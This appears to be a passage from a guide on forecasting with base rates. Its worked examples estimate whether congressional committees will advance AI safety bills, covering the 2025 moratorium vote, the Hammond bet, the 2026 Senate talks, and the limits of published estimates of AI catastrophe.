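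The mixed class in the earlier example has this structure. The 5% figure was right for someone who knew only that the bills were in committee, and 62% and 2% were right for someone who knew the chairmen. None of these figures is a bill's real chance, which Dawid says does not exist. He advises people who have the more detailed information to use it.

Disagreements between forecasters are easier to resolve with many bills than with one. Roth and Tolbert point out that when two forecasters often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form a reference class. Say one analyst gives each of 40 bills a 30% chance of advancing and another gives each 5%. The first expects 12 to advance and the second expects 2. If 11 advance, the second analyst's figures for those bills were too low, and she can correct them. Two methods therefore can't keep disagreeing widely about a large share of cases and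 both stay consistent with the results. A group that follows only one bill can't run this test and may have to accept the disagreement.

### Consulting several classes

David Manheim, who has competed as a superforecaster (one of the top performers in Tetlock's tournaments), recommends consulting several reference classes. In *Multitudinous outside views*, he looks for a class that would show how likely Kim Jong-un is to stay alive. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant than relatives, and dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Gaddafi seem more relevant still, but Kim is the only member of that class. Manheim argues that people can't say which cases are similar until they have a model of what drives the outcome. A demographer and a political scientist will pick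 different classes because they have different models.

He also considered Tesla's share price, which had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year and then stood at $1,800. Past prices were a useless guide, so Manheim preferred to look at options, whose prices reflect how far traders expect the shares to move. Several readers complained that he hadn't explained how to choose between outside views, and one offered $100 to anyone who could. Manheim replied that weighting the reference classes was better than nothing but that a good model mattered more. If share prices move more or less at random, a forecaster needs a record of how much they move rather than of their past levels, and the choice of similar companies to include in that record matters less.

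The policy group compares several classes mainly to find out whether the choice of class matters. If committees take up 3% of AI bills, 5% of all bills and 7% of bills from junior members, the group doesn't need to choose, because every figure is below its 10% threshold. But if this chairman takes up 20% of the bills he receives, the group has to choose a class and should ask why bills advance in his committee.

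### Updating on a promise

Now suppose the chairman publicly promises a committee vote on the bill. The group can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to adjust the base rate if it can estimate how often chairmen who act make such promises first, and how often chairmen who don't act make them. Suppose the group's records show a promise in 60% of cases where the chairman acted and in 5% of cases where he did not (both figures are invented).

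Of 2,000 past bills, chairmen took up 100, or 5%. They had promised a vote on 60 of those 100. They had also promised a vote on 95 of the 1,900 bills that they never took up. That makes 155 promises, of which chairmen kept 60, so the probability after a promise is 60/155, or about 39%. In odds, the calculation is

(5/95) × (0.60/0.05) = (1/19) × 12 = 12/19

and odds of 12 to 19 are a probability of 12/31, which is again 39%. The 12 is the likelihood ratio.

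The estimate has risen almost eightfold, yet the chairman will still probably not act. This surprises people who consider only the 60% of chairmen who acted after promising to. The share of inactive chairmen who had made the same promise, 5%, matters as much. It is much harder to find out, because the press rarely reports on votes that chairmen promised and never held. If that share were 10%, the estimate would be 24%, and if it were 20%, the estimate would be 14%. All three estimates are above the group's threshold. To lift the estimate from 5% to 10%, a promise only has to be a little over twice as common among chairmen who act as among those who don't.

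The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a large adjustment needs. A commenter under Manheim's post described an argument over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3%, and objected that the evidence was too weak to justify raising it to 10%. The forecaster was right that this was a large adjustment, since it would require a likelihood ratio of about 37. The commenter thought that mortality tables were the wrong place to start, because most of the danger to Maxwell did not come from natural causes. She survived, but that did little to settle the argument because her survival was likely under both forecasts.

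### How far a short record should move the estimate

Apart from his promise, the chairman has a record on AI bills. He has taken up 3 of the 4 that have come to him, a rate of 75%, compared with 5% for his class. The best estimate is between these two rates, at a point that depends on how much chairmen differ from one another.

Statisticians often describe these differences with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). The average chance in the class is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more closely the members cluster around that average. After a chairman has acted on k of n bills, the estimate for his next bill is

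(a + k) / (a + b + n)

We can picture this with the urn Dawid uses in discussing Karl's exams. Here the urn starts with 1 red ball for acting and 19 black balls for not acting, so 5% are red. After each bill, we add a red ball if the chairman acted and a black ball if not. Once we have added three red balls and one black, 4 of the 24 balls are red and the estimate is 17%, which is the same calculation as for Beta(1, 19).

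The urn for Beta(0.1, 1.9) starts with the same proportions but a tenth as many balls, 0.1 red and 1.9 black. Each bill still adds a whole ball, so the same record now gives 3.1 red balls out of 6, or 52%.

Beta(1, 19) describes a fairly uniform class. Nearly 99% of its chairmen have less than a 20% chance of acting on a given bill, and only about two in a million are more likely than not to act. A chairman from this class who acts on three bills out of four is almost certainly an ordinary one who has had an unusual run, so the estimate stays fairly close to the average. Beta(0.1, 1.9) describes a mixed class. About 69% of its chairmen have less than a 1% chance of acting, but about one in 44 is more likely than not to act. If a chairman from this class acts on three bills out of four, the group has good evidence that he is one of the keen ones.

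Moving a case's own record towards the class average like this is called *shrinkage*. The chairman's 75% gets a weight of n/(a + b + n), which is one sixth in the uniform class and two thirds in the mixed one. The weight grows with the length of the record, so after a hundred bills the two priors would give similar answers.

Both priors have a mean of 5%, so the group can't choose between them using the base rate. It has to look at how consistently chairmen behave. A simple check is to count how many of the chairmen who took up the first AI bill sent to them also took up the second. About 10% would in the uniform class and about 37% in the mixed class. The group should use the records of all chairmen, especially if it noticed this chairman because his record was striking.

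The group can combine the promise with the record, but multiplying the odds by the full likelihood ratio may count some of the evidence twice. A ratio of 12 would raise an estimate of 17% to 71%, and an estimate of 52% to 93%. If chairmen with strong records are also the ones who make promises and keep them, part of the 12 comes from their keenness, which their records already reflect. The group should ask how much more often promises precede action among chairmen with similar records, and use a smaller ratio if it has too few cases to tell.

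### The case for staying near the base rate

Many experienced forecasters would distrust all of this, with good reason. Every sponsor can give reasons why his bill is different, such as bipartisan support, a chairman who likes it and a worried public. Most bills that died had supporters who said similar things, and the base rate already reflects those failures. Beck advises keeping the base rate when in doubt.

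Vivid detail makes such special pleading more persuasive. In another experiment from the Kahneman and Tversky paper on engineers and lawyers, one group estimated how many graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group read a description of a student and judged how similar he was to people in each field, and a third predicted which field he was in. The predictions matched the similarity judgments much more closely than the estimated numbers of students. A chairman's passionate speech may likewise persuade a lobbyist that a vote is coming, because the chairman sounds like someone about to schedule one. The remedy is to ask how often chairmen who did nothing gave similar speeches, but people rarely have that figure and may not think to look for it.

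Small samples can mislead even analysts who check individual records. If a hundred chairmen each have exactly a 5% chance of taking up any bill, and each has received four, about 19 will have acted at least once by luck alone, giving them personal rates of 25% or more. An analyst looking for chairmen who are unusually likely to act would wrongly pick out these 19. Shrinking each rate toward the class average corrects for this, but only if the analyst has a fair idea of how much the true rates vary within the class.

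Another problem is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in old data for patterns that will continue. Dawid discusses a study that scanned the brains of released offenders while they did a simple task. Of those with low activity in one region, 52% were rearrested within four years, compared with 31% of those with high activity. That gap overstated the case for departing from the average. When other researchers tested the model on people whose data had not been used to fit it, adding brain activity improved its accuracy by less than 3%. The original team redid its analysis and also found that its first estimates were too high, though by less than the other researchers had found.

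Manheim, who does not defend relying on a single reference class, has noticed a similar problem in forecasts of COVID deaths. People who extended a straight line knew the method was crude and left wide margins for error. Others built an epidemic model, ran it a hundred times, and trusted the narrow range it produced, but then conditions changed as schools reopened or treatment improved. He thinks a little extra complexity can improve a forecast slightly on average while making its stated uncertainty much worse.

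Dawid gives the example of a prisoner called Cain who is up for parole. Using everything known about Cain might allow a sharper forecast, but the more detailed the information, the harder it is to make forecasts that match what happens. Dawid credits the psychologist Paul Meehl with the finding that doctors, lawyers and psychiatrists often have great confidence in judgments of this kind that are far from valid. A parole board might therefore do better to use a few simple characteristics, which Dawid suggests the law could even specify.

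These arguments show that people often adjust badly, so an analyst should need good evidence before making a large adjustment. They don't show that an analyst who has such evidence should stay at the class average. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes being permitted to use a base rate as one's probability from being required to use it. A group that knows nothing else about a bill can reasonably use 5%. But if it has reliable records of promises and this chairman has made one, staying at 5% ignores that evidence.

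### Two forecasts about Congress

In August 2023 Samuel Hammond bet publicly against the base rate. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), he acknowledged that the base rate favored Congress doing nothing, but argued that it was unreliable for AI. He wrote that Congress is usually slow but passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He expected AI to give Congress a similar shock, perhaps within 12 to 18 months.

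If Congress passed a major AI regulation and the president signed it by 10 January 2025, Ezra Brodey would pay Hammond $400. If not, Hammond would pay Brodey $800. If p is the probability of such a law by that date, Hammond would break even when 400p = 800(1 − p), or p = 2/3. Someone who cared only about the money should have taken Hammond's side only if they thought the probability was at least 67%. Yet the same post says that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms", which doesn't fit a figure of 67%. People also make public bets to draw attention to an argument, so Hammond may have been less confident than the stakes suggest.

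The terms were generous to Hammond. The law had to meet only one of a long list of criteria, and it did not have to be good or comprehensive. The list in a prediction market on the same event, *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, ranges from consent for the use of personal data to disclosure of the computing power used in training. Even guidelines for testing AI where human safety is at risk would have counted.

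Hammond appears to have lost all the same. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated in January that no federal legislation regulating AI had passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had reported the previous June that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI and no prohibitions on it. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced in Congress since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense laws, so someone might still argue that a clause in one of them met the bet's loose terms. There seems to be no public record that either man settled the bet or that Hammond paid the $800.

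One lost bet doesn't show that 67% was unreasonable, because events with that probability fail to happen a third of the time. But the argument had a weakness that was visible beforehand. Hammond was in effect describing a mixed class, in which Congress does little in ordinary times and a great deal in a crisis. That may well be true, but the forecast then depends on the chance of a crisis before the deadline. If Congress had a 90% chance of passing a law in an AI crisis and a 5% chance otherwise (invented figures), reaching 67% would require a 73% chance of a crisis within 17 months. The CARES Act is evidence only for something like the 90%. For the chance of a crisis, Hammond relied mostly on his expectation of rapid AI progress.

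A later question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes...*, had much stricter terms. It covered only laws enacted before 1 January 2026 that explicitly mentioned AI and imposed binding requirements on it. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. The forecast had already been 1% in July, according to the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page.

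Forecasters who stayed close to the historical record did well here, but a single result can't show that 1% was a better forecast than 5%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0025, both excellent, while a forecast of 67% would have scored 0.45. The question's strict wording also mattered. In May 2025 the president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* calls it the first federal statute specifically on AI-generated content. RAND's background note put it outside the question because it governs what people publish, not AI systems themselves. It might have counted under Hammond's looser terms if the president had signed it by the bet's January deadline. Anyone who takes a base rate from past AI laws first has to choose one of these definitions.

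### Testing an adjustment

An analyst who wants to depart from the base rate can check her adjustment in three ways. The first is to ask whether she named the evidence in advance. Before looking closely at the chairman, she can write down what would change her mind, such as a promised vote or a date on the committee's calendar, and by how much. Otherwise she may pick out whatever supports the answer she already favors. Hammond did this in part, by publishing his terms and a deadline. But he also wrote that it was hard to know in advance what would prompt Congress to act, so for most of the 17 months little could have counted against his forecast.

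She should also test the evidence on cases she did not use to find it. If the 60% and 5% for promises came from older sessions of Congress, she can count promises again in more recent ones. If chairmen in those sessions made promises in 35% of the cases where they acted and 15% of the cases where they did not, the likelihood ratio would fall from 12 to 2.3, and the estimate after a promise would fall from 39% to 11%, barely above the threshold. With only a handful of recent cases, the new ratio would also be uncertain, so she should not treat 11% as exact either.

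Last, she can ask whether she would have moved as far in the other direction. Hammond argued that an election year "arguably cuts both ways", but most of the effects he described made a law more likely, so he might not have lowered his estimate in a year without an election. For promises, Bayes' rule gives the exact adjustment. If a promise raises the estimate from 5% to 39%, no promise has to lower it. Chairmen made no promise on 1,845 of the 2,000 bills and took up 40 of those, so the estimate without a promise is 2.2%. An analyst who goes up to 39% after every promise but otherwise stays at 5% will give an average forecast of 7.6%, about one and a half times the true rate.

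## Estimating whether a committee chairman will advance an AI bill

The policy group's 5% was invented. Committees in the US House of Representatives have historically approved about 13% of the bills they receive. Researchers have tested how much forecasts improve when the forecaster knows who sponsored a bill, what it contains and how the chairman would probably vote on it.

### What a chairman controls

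A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to one or more of about twenty specialized committees. The committee may hold hearings and then a *markup*, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to recommend it to the full chamber. The House and Senate must then pass the same text. Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, its sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next one.

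The chairman comes from the majority party and largely decides which bills get a hearing or a markup. He seldom needs to reject a bill, since one he leaves off the schedule dies without a vote. A bill can still advance without him if a majority of House members sign a petition to pull it out of committee, the Senate majority leader brings it up without committee approval, or party leaders attach its text to a spending or defense bill. These routes take a lot of effort or the help of someone more powerful, so a chairman can usually block a bill alone, but to pass one he needs the votes of his committee and then of people he doesn't control.

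### What the published rates count

The 13% comes from *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012), which covers the 51,762 bills introduced in the House from 1993 to the start of 2011. Committees recommended 6,828 of them, or 13.2%. Nearly 90% of recommended bills go on to survive a vote of the full chamber.

A bill backed by a chairman can still be far from safe. Committees and party leaders mostly avoid spending time on bills that would lose, so the bills that reach a vote tend to have the votes already. A divisive AI bill that a chairman forced through his committee would be unusual among them, and the 90% figure would be a poor guide to its chances.

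*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) has the largest count of bills becoming law. It covers 68,863 House and Senate bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513, or about 4%, became law. Combining the two sources shows roughly where bills fail, though the years and chambers differ. If 13% get through committee and 90% of those pass their first chamber, about 12% get that far, and only a third of those become law. Nay's 4% was accurate for its period but is now out of date as a starting point. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and 274 became law, which is under 2%.

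Counts like these track bills by number, which is a poor guide to what Congress enacted. Nay gives the example of a 30-page bill on tsunami warnings that became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act, a law about medical research. That counts as a success for the tsunami bill. But if party leaders copy a bill's text into a defense law, the original bill counts as a failure. This matters for AI because nearly half of the enacted AI bills that the Congressional Research Service found were provisions in spending or defense laws.

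*From Proposals to Enactment*, a 2025 study of why AI safety bills stall in Congress, is the source of the best-known figure for AI bills alone. Only 4.23% of the US AI bills in its data reached any terminal outcome. This measures something different from Nay's 4%, because a terminal outcome, taken literally, could be a defeat as well as a law, so the share that became law may be lower. The figure is also of little use for estimating what committees do, because a bill that a committee approved and the full chamber then ignored never reached a terminal outcome. If the data include bills from a Congress that was still in session, some of those bills had not yet had time to reach one.

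In the same study, bills with more sponsors made less progress, the opposite of what most lobbyists would expect. This is a correlation, and one possible explanation is that members readily sign bills they know will stall. Still, an analyst should hesitate before treating a long list of sponsors as evidence that a bill will advance.

State legislatures look far more productive than Congress. Of the 1,065 AI bills in the states in 2025, 219 (21%) became law. Because this figure counts laws, the contrast with Congress is at least as large as it looks. But the figure pools fifty legislatures with different rules, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office. It also depends on what the compilers counted as an AI bill, since a bill that adds one sentence about AI to a school budget is much easier to pass than one regulating developers. Someone following a bill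 in California or Texas needs that state's own rate, and the share of bills that become law is the wrong rate for predicting whether a committee will act.

### How much the chairman's preferences add

Yano and colleagues studied what separates the 13% of bills that survive from the rest. They fitted statistical models to 45,191 bills from 1993 to the end of 2008, then used them to predict, yes or no, whether each of the 6,571 bills introduced in the next Congress would survive.

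| Method | Share of bills predicted wrongly | Survivors found, out of 828 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that every bill dies | 12.6% | 0 |
| Facts about the sponsor and timing, no text | 11.8% | 119 |
| The same, plus the chairman's estimated vote | 10.8% | 232 |
| The same, plus the whole committee's estimated votes | 10.9% | 232 |
| The same facts, plus the bill's words | 9.8% | 287 |
| Everything combined | 9.6% | 314 |

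The facts in the second row included the sponsor's party and state, whether the sponsor sat on the committee or chaired it, and the month of introduction. The next two rows required the committee members' views on each bill. Committees do much of their work in private, so the researchers estimated those views from the text of the bill and how members had voted on the House floor.

The chairman's estimated vote did as well as the whole committee's. The difference between 10.8% and 10.9% is 12 bills out of 6,571, which is too small to mean much. This fits the idea that the chairman decides, but it doesn't prove it, because a chairman's votes resemble those of his party colleagues on the committee. (Using only the majority members' votes gave 11.3%, slightly worse than using the chairman's alone.)

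Adding the chairman's vote improved the model only modestly. It still missed 596 of the 828 bills that survived, or 72%. It was more reliable when it predicted survival, and was right about 232 of those 343 bills. The bill's text improved the predictions more than the chairman's vote did.

These results may understate what the policy group could learn. An estimate from floor votes is a weak substitute for knowing what a chairman has said about a particular bill. The error rate also leaves out many changes in probability that matter to the group. A model that correctly raised a bill's chances from 13% to 40% would still predict that it dies, so the error rate would not improve, even though 40% is well above the group's 10% threshold for preparing.

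Yano and colleagues also found that their model's predictions got worse when they added which committee had each bill, and they left that information out. Committees differed enormously in how often they recommended bills. Appropriations, which handles annual spending, recommended about half of its bills, while Ways and Means, which handles taxes, recommended only 7%. The researchers suspected that these differences did not carry over well from one Congress to the next.

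A difference between groups is therefore useful for forecasting only if it lasts. Party is a clearer example. In 2005 and 2006, when Republicans controlled the House, 16.9% of Republican bills survived committee, compared with 5.1% of Democratic bills. In the two years after Democrats won control, the rates were 8.5% for Republican bills and 18.0% for Democratic ones. Anyone who still expected Republican bills to do better would have been badly wrong. Majority status would have been a reliable guide, because in all nine Congresses studied, majority members' bills survived between 14.5% and 21% of the time and minority members' bills between 3.4% and 8.5%.

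### Why forecasts improve as a bill advances

Nay forecast whether bills would become law and scored the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. He trained a model on earlier Congresses, used it to predict the next one, and repeated this for seven Congresses. Predicting every bill's chances from its chamber's past enactment rate scored 0.035. The full model used the bill's text and facts about its sponsor, committee and timing. It scored 0.029 with only the information known at introduction, and 0.021 with the latest text and updated facts.

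The full model scored about 17% lower than the base rate at introduction and about 40% lower later. At introduction, the text alone scored 0.035, no better than the base rate, while facts about the sponsor and timing scored 0.031 without any text. The 40% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that a bill's wording largely determines its fate.

Much of the later improvement probably comes from progress the bill has already made. For 87% of bills, the latest text is the original one. A bill has a newer version mainly if a committee or chamber has worked on it. If all the bills that became law were among the other 13%, a bill with a newer version would have about a 28% chance of becoming law, regardless of its wording. A bill's length can also indicate progress. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a short measure on housing taxes for service members and had grown to 906 pages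 shortly before it passed.

Anyone buying or building such a forecast should therefore ask how accurate it was at the stage when the decision must be made. The policy group needs weeks to prepare testimony, so it has to decide before the markup and can't use a model that becomes accurate only after the committee has rewritten the bill.

### One senator and the 2025 moratorium

Neither study included data on a vote like the one in July 2025, when the Senate decided whether to stop states from regulating AI. In May, the House had passed a large tax and spending bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

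Some earlier forecasts relied on that rule. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, was among the senators who doubted that the moratorium would survive it. This was a sensible argument from a reference class, since the rule often blocks policy changes with little effect on the budget. But Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, let it through.

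Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined them. Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it, as did Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws of that kind. She withdrew her support the next day and offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

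A forecast on the evening of 29 June that some moratorium would pass was reasonable, but it was out of date about a day later. The final margin of 99 to 1 is also a misleading measure of the Senate's views on overriding state AI laws. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the moratorium was probably lost, and its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. In 2026, senators were negotiating over a bill that would override state AI laws.

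### A willing chairman in 2026

Several frameworks for regulating AI were circulating in Congress by June 2026. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require large developers to publish how they handle risks, including the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The override also put off some Democrats, and by mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

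The Senate looked more promising. Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, then the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 11 September Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill under negotiation the most likely vehicle for action that year, though senators disagreed about how far it should go. Three days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Thune said guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*.

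The chairman and the majority leader both wanted a bill and were helping to write it. An analyst who had counted old promises, as in the policy group's earlier calculation, might have put the chance of a markup very high. But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and wanted to go ahead, but had no bipartisan agreement. Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

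Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved a bill without Democrats, but Cruz probably saw no point because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and his party had 53. A chairman who looks ahead like this won't schedule a bill he favors if it is likely to fail later, so a bill's chance of clearing the committee partly depends on its chances in later stages.

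Cruz also told reporters in mid-September that his committee was working hard on a possible markup, but that the question was whether the parties would agree. Roll Call reported this two weeks before the talks stalled. An analyst should have treated his statement as a conditional promise and estimated the chance of an agreement. Suppose Cruz had a 90% chance of holding a markup with an agreement and a 5% chance without one, and that an agreement was 20% likely (all invented figures). The chance of a markup would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. His enthusiasm affects only the 90% and the 5%, while the 20% depends on what Klobuchar and her colleagues would accept.

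Other members had their own bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and evaluate risks such as loss of control. They pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the proposal, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see any proposal getting to a vote. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

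### Who will hold the chairs in January 2027

On 3 November Democrats won the House and the Senate. Their Senate majority will be 56 to 44, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Every bill described above will then have to be reintroduced, and every relevant committee will have a Democratic chairman.

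The majority party picks Senate chairmen by seniority, party rules and internal votes, with seniority usually counting most, as Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains. On the Commerce Committee, that points to Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat and a former chair. In October she published a six-point AI framework, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards for the most advanced models. The government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and developers would have to report serious failures.

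Cantwell's framework is better evidence than a speech because it commits her to particular measures. It goes further than a bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year, which directed the agency to develop voluntary testing standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the six principles as a guide for legislation. But the framework had no legislative text, so the committee had nothing to mark up yet. A committee aide told Roll Call that it might become several bills and that the aim was bipartisan legislation, the same condition that had held up Cruz.

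Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the likely chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that in July he threatened a nationwide moratorium on new data centers unless AI got guardrails. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee and has promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Trahan, who is not in line for either chair, plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models. In the Senate, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to lead the Judiciary Committee. None of them appears to have announced a date for marking up an AI safety bill.

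The majority leader controls which bills reach the Senate floor, and Democrats chose Chuck Schumer for that role on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). One AI-related priority he had named for the new year was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers, which is a different subject from testing models. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) had published a letter asking both candidates for leader to have a plan for AI regulation on their first day and to consider a select committee on AI. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to regulate quickly. A select committee would add another chairman with a role in AI policy, but Hickenlooper describes it as complementing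 the existing committees, which would presumably still mark up most bills.

Hearings are more likely than markups because they don't require agreement on a text. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. Jenner & Block note that most House chairmen can issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees, including Commerce, require a vote or the senior minority member's agreement. A group that mainly produces testimony should estimate the chance of a hearing separately, since it could be high even when the chance of a law is tiny.

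### An illustrative estimate for one bill

This example estimates whether the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing AI systems would become law in the Congress that ends in January 2029, while Trump is still president. It assumes that the two senators reintroduce the bill in 2027, that it goes to the Senate Commerce Committee, and that Cantwell chairs the committee. The figures below are rough judgments, chosen to show the method.

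Each probability assumes that the bill has passed the earlier stages. Each stage has two probabilities, one with an AI disaster and one without, because a disaster could change the politics of the bill. In Claims Journal, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, argues that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a crisis early in the new Congress.

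| Stage | Who decides | Without a crisis | After a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors introduce it again | Hawley and Blumenthal | 90% | 90% |
| Committee holds a markup | Cantwell | 35% | 75% |
| Committee approves it | Committee majority | 90% | 90% |
| Senate passes it | Schumer, then 60 senators | 25% | 60% |
| House passes the same text | House leaders and majority | 60% | 80% |
| It becomes law | Trump, or two thirds of both chambers | 5% | 50% |

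Whether the bill gets a markup depends mostly on Cantwell, as committee chair. The 35% estimate starts from the 14.5% to 21% rate for House bills by majority members, because no Senate figure was available. Cantwell's framework calls for government testing and lists loss of control as a risk, which is a reason to raise the estimate. It shouldn't go much higher, though, because she may prefer to write her own bill. She would give the central role to the standards agency, which is in the Commerce Department, while Hawley's bill gives it to the Energy Department. Hawley will also be in the minority, so if the bill is introduced under his name, its starting rate is closer to the 3.4% to 8.5% for minority members' bills. Its chances would be better if Blumenthal were the lead sponsor instead.

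Multiplying down the columns gives a 32% chance of a markup without a crisis and 68% after one. The bill's chance of becoming law is 0.2% without a crisis and 15% after one. Weighting the no-crisis column by 80% and the crisis column by 20% gives a 39% chance of a markup and a 3.1% chance of becoming law.

Suppose Cantwell promises a markup and is certain to keep her word. The chance of a markup rises to 90%, and the other 10% is the chance that nobody introduces the bill. The chance of a law rises only to 4.4%. If all 56 Democrats and Hawley voted for the bill, it would still need three more Republicans to reach 60 votes. Republicans might ask in return that the bill preempt state laws, which Cantwell has opposed if the federal standard is too weak. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if all senators voted, 67 senators, including ten Republicans besides Hawley. If instead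 the president were 90% likely to sign whatever reached him, and Cantwell's chances stayed as in the table, the chance of a law would be 8.3%.

Nearly all of the 3.1% comes from the crisis column, so the forecast depends heavily on the 20% chance of a crisis. At a 5% chance the forecast would be 0.9%, and at 40% it would be 6%. Samuel Hammond's lost bet on a federal AI law had the same weakness. An analyst can also go wrong by averaging each stage over the two columns before multiplying. The averages are 90%, 43%, 90%, 32%, 64% and 14%, and their product is 1.0%, about a third of the right answer. Each average is accurate, but multiplying them treats the stages as independent, when a crisis would raise the chances at several stages at once.

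The table leaves out one route. Mills points out that Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defense authorization bill. That could enact the substance of Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal without a markup in Commerce, even though a count of bills would record their bill as having died in committee.

The policy group doesn't need to settle how likely a crisis is, because it prepares for a markup if the chance is above 10%, and the chance is well above that in both columns. The group should leave the testimony unwritten only if Cantwell's own probability is below about 11%. A company deciding whether to spend heavily now on complying with the bill has to look at the last row, where her support makes little difference.

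## What an average hides in estimates of AI catastrophe

The forecast for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill depended on an invented 20% chance of an AI crisis. Forecasters can estimate how often committees act from thousands of old bills, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of one.

People publish probabilities of AI catastrophe anyway, and policymakers quote them. Strictly speaking, these figures are not base rates but averages over analogies with past events, the opinions of people who disagree, or possible worlds in which AI is more or less dangerous. Such an average can hide differences, just as the 5% hid the keen chairman, but an analyst can't reveal them by sorting past cases.

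### Averaging over analogies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, list events that people have used as stand-ins, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

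Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst finds that none of twelve major technologies wiped out the people who invented it, and that a more intelligent species wiped out its rivals in six of twelve cases. Weighting the two rates equally gives a 25% risk from AI. Weighting them nine to one in favor of the technologies gives 5%. Even if both counts are accurate, the estimate depends almost entirely on the weights, which the analyst had to make up.

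In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of AI skeptics and worried experts, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. But humans hunted those mammals and took their land. Whether AI would do anything comparable depends on its goals and on how much control people keep, and more examples of extinct mammals would not help predict either.

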